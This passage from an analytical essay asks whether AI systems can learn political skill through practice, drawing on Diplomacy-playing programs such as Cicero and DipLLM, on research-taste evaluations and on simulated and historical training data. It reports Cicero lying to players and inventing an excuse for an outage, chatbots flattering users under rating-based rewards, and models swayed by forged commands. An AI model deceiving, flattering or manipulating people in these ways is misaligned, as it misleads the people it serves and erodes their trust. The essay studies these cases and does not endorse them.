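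where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move is worth 0.1 more. If λ is 1, the program chooses the bold move 11% of the time, hardly more often than people do. If λ is 0.1 it does so 23% of the time, and if λ is 0.02, 94%. With a moderate penalty, the program follows custom where custom costs little and departs from it where the gain is large.

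The researchers then ran 200 games, each with one program and six people, still without messages. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, which followed later in 2022, could also negotiate. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues started with a small language model trained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games.

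1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and from its conversations, assuming that people would play partly from habit and partly to win.
2. It chose its own moves, and the moves it wanted the player it was talking to to make.
3. The language model wrote a message that fitted those moves.
4. Filters discarded messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

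Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose other players did not know it was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

Cicero's success probably owed more to its tactics than to skilful negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. Meaningful messages gained them at most about 0.2 supply centres more than random ones, while playing France rather than Russia gained them 2.8. The researchers also ran 24 games with people who knew that a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them, but when it suggested moves that people had not already planned, they adopted only 10.9%, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from other people.

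We can infer little from Cicero's weakness at persuasion about whether practice can teach it, because Cicero never practised talking. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so Cicero practised only the moves and learned to talk by imitating the recorded messages. It also evaluated messages only by their likely effect on the current turn, not on relationships over the rest of the game.

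### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), after going through the game transcripts in *AI Deception*, called it an expert liar. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been fooled. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it planned the attack before making the promise. In another game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

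Cicero's design helps explain the disagreement. Its makers tried to make it honest by training it to write messages that matched its current plan. But it revised the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and its filters held back messages that would have warned a victim. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that the deception came from pursuing a goal in a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans.

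The transcripts show that Cicero could deceive, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real and the software could not detect a false offer of alliance. Cicero may well have been more reliable than its human opponents, yet they suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. They were on the lookout for a machine, so this result may not apply to people who aren't.

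### What DipLLM changed

In *DipLLM* (2025), Xu, Chai and colleagues started from a general language model and trained it to choose orders one unit at a time, so that each decision took account of the ones before it. They estimate that this took 1.5% as much game data as Cicero needed. In a pool of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither able to search ahead. In a separate test against six copies of Cicero that could search ahead, DipLLM still scored more than an equal share.

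The players in these games could not send messages, and none were human, so DipLLM's results provide no evidence about negotiation. DipLLM also relied heavily on human play that the 1.5% figure doesn't count. It learned from games played by DipNet, a program that Paquette, Lu and colleagues had trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). The method that scored the moves also favoured human-like play.

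DipLLM suggests that wide reading can reduce the amount of practice a learner needs. When Xu and colleagues gave DipLLM and DipNet the same new games to learn from, DipLLM started behind because it had no experience of Diplomacy. It had overtaken DipNet after 100 games and was well ahead after 500. The fifth premise depends on how much practice a learner needs, and that depends partly on what the learner has already read.

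### Research taste

Scientists often say that research taste, the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, comes only from years in a good laboratory. This is the sort of judgment Polanyi had in mind. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of research taste on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a model.

Human and AI researchers designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI programmer ran everyone's experiments, to keep programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, so it could reach the same score in less than half the time. With only eight tasks, the true figure could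 be from about 1.2 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

This is good evidence that a trained system can acquire judgment that experts find hard to put into words. It is less clear that practice was responsible. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that research taste may be improving as a by-product of general training. That possibility should worry the sceptic more, because it would mean that developers didn't need to design practice specifically for this skill.

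The tasks were unusually good for learning, however, because scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes and chance affected it very little. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks and did not say how they calculated it, the model's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, though, and a drop of this size on four tasks could be due to chance. TasteVal also gave everyone a problem to solve, so it did not test the choice of problem, which many scientists consider the most important part of taste.

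Models do worse when they are scored against other people's opinions. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. It estimates that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some political judgments can be checked against events, as when a roll call shows whether the whip counted votes correctly. Others can be checked only against colleagues' opinions, such as whether an ambitious member seems ready for a ministry.

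### Few cases and adapting opponents

A politician gets much less feedback than a researcher who can get a score in ten minutes. Suppose a whip's side wins 55% of close votes when the whip offers favours early and 50% when the whip offers them late. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the whip would need to try each approach on about 1,560 bills. House whips ran 55 counts a year in the late 1990s, and at that rate the trial would take more than half a century. The whip can learn much faster about individual members, since a full count covers about two hundred of them.

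People and models can both draw lessons from results that were due to chance. In TasteVal, the best human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. A model that rarely checks would draw confident conclusions from a single election, as many campaign consultants do.

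Opponents can also learn to exploit a trained system. The two-player version of DORA beat top human players, but a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained solely to beat DORA won about 90% of its games against it. A widely used AI system for politics could be vulnerable in the same way, because a rival could buy access to a copy and search for weaknesses in private. Developers could keep retraining the system against such rivals, but a politician who finds a new trick has little reason to reveal it before it matters.

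### Practising on simulated people

Simulated people can help with the shortage of cases. A developer can have one model play a senator and another play the whip, and run the conversation a million times. This is only useful if the simulated senator reacts like a real one, and researchers often fail to check that. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which tested the simulation only by whether the behaviour looked plausible. They also cite evidence that models playing different people agree with one another too readily and misrepresent the groups they are meant to represent.

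Models can predict the average reaction of thousands of Americans to a survey experiment fairly well, so simulated voters may be a reasonable practice ground for choosing messages. Simulated legislators look much less reliable. In the contests against people at Berkeley, models accepted deals without a counteroffer more often than people did, so a whip who trained on such partners would learn that opening offers usually succeed. In Diplomacy, a fake administrator's command swayed a small model more than any argument did, and a system that practised on that model would learn to forge commands.

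Practice also magnifies the effect of small errors in the simulation, because a learner keeps whatever scores best. Suppose a system tries 1,000 ways of asking for a vote, and each actually works 20% of the time. If the simulation's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction, the best of the 1,000 will appear to work about 36% of the time. The system will confidently adopt it but gain nothing, and more practice in the same simulation will not reveal the mistake.

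Developers could keep simulated people close to real behaviour by having them imitate records of it, as Diplodocus's developers did with more than 100,000 recorded games of Diplomacy. Nobody has a comparable collection of private talks between whips and senators, so developers may be able to simulate voters accurately long before they can simulate a cabinet.

### Learning from real conversations

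More than a billion people use AI, and many ask for help with a difficult boss or a family quarrel. These conversations involve real people, so a developer does not have to worry about whether a simulation is accurate. But they seldom include the outcome, because someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord usually leaves before the landlord replies. The model also receives only one side of the quarrel.

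A model trained without data on results can still learn to imitate people. Training on 12.9 million real messages made Cicero fluent enough to pass as a person in its league, but it was only about half as persuasive as people who knew they might be talking to a machine. Imitation may also explain Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend, because human players make similar excuses.

Developers can ask users to rate the answers, but the ratings reward whatever pleases the user. Park and colleagues describe how chatbots tend to agree with users, whether or not they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery is a political skill of a sort, but a minister may lose office if an adviser says the votes are there when they are not.

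A better score would be based on what happened afterwards, such as whether the landlord made the repair. Companies already have records of whether a sales conversation led to a purchase or a support conversation solved the problem. A system could learn a lot from these records about persuasion, and about bargaining where prices are negotiable. It would learn less about keeping an ally for ten years, because most customers never need to trust the same agent twice.

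### Learning from past decisions

Historical records include the outcomes of decisions, which conversations lack. A developer can give a model everything known before a decision, ask it to predict the outcome, and score the prediction against what happened. Le and colleagues collected 1,233 laws and policies on AI for this purpose. A model they trained on such records predicted who would gain or lose from a policy better than models that only received the evidence in their instructions.

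The same project had too few cases to train on, with an average of only 3.2 records from before 2024 for each type of organisation or group that a policy might affect. Le and colleagues raised the average to 63.9, which is enough, by grouping types that play similar roles. But a model trained on these groups may predict that a chip maker will behave like a cloud computing company, when the two may want opposite things from the same bill.

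A model may also already know how a case turned out. Developers can remove later events from the case file, but not from what the model read in pretraining. A model that advises Kennedy to trade away the missiles in Turkey might have good judgment, or might have read how the crisis ended. Training on such cases rewards memory as much as judgment, and memory will not help with the next crisis. Developers can avoid this problem by using only events from after the model's training data ends, but that leaves far fewer cases.

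Even a perfect record shows only what happened after the choice somebody made. Leaders usually call a vote when they expect to win, as they do with early elections, so a model trained on roll calls could wrongly conclude that calling a vote is itself a good way to pass a bill. A human apprentice would probably avoid this mistake after seeing the master quietly drop a bill on the morning of the planned vote. A model could avoid it too if the records included the bills that leaders dropped and their reasons, but leaders prefer not to publicize these.

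### The shortage of trials

The three routes therefore work best for the parts of politics that happen often. Campaign messages, routine bargaining and vote counts provide many cases and fairly quick feedback. The sceptic can concede these cases and still hold that the struggles that decide who rules, such as coups, successions and the fall of governments, are too rare and too varied to practise. Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI that trial and error in the real world is slow and needs other people's help, and this applies most strongly to these struggles. A failed attempt may also be the last, if the people in charge switch the system off in response.

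But human politicians face the same shortage, since even a long career includes only a few such struggles. If a few are enough to make someone skilled, the shortage need not stop a machine. If they are not, veterans lack the skill too, and their success in these struggles comes from something else, such as standing or luck.

The sceptic can reasonably answer that people come to their first political crisis after decades of dealing with parents, rivals and colleagues, and probably with some inborn feeling for how to deal with people, so a few big cases may teach them a lot. A model that lacks this background might need many more. DipLLM's quick progress suggests that training on text can provide some of the background, but Diplomacy, unlike politics, has fixed rules.

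A system could also gain experience from smaller political contests. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, and a system that advised a few thousand of them could follow more votes in a year than any politician sees in a lifetime. It would need permission to learn from those votes, and someone would have to record how each one turned out. Lessons from a zoning dispute may not carry over to a cabinet revolt, but ministers who started out as town councillors also hope that their local experience will help them in national office.
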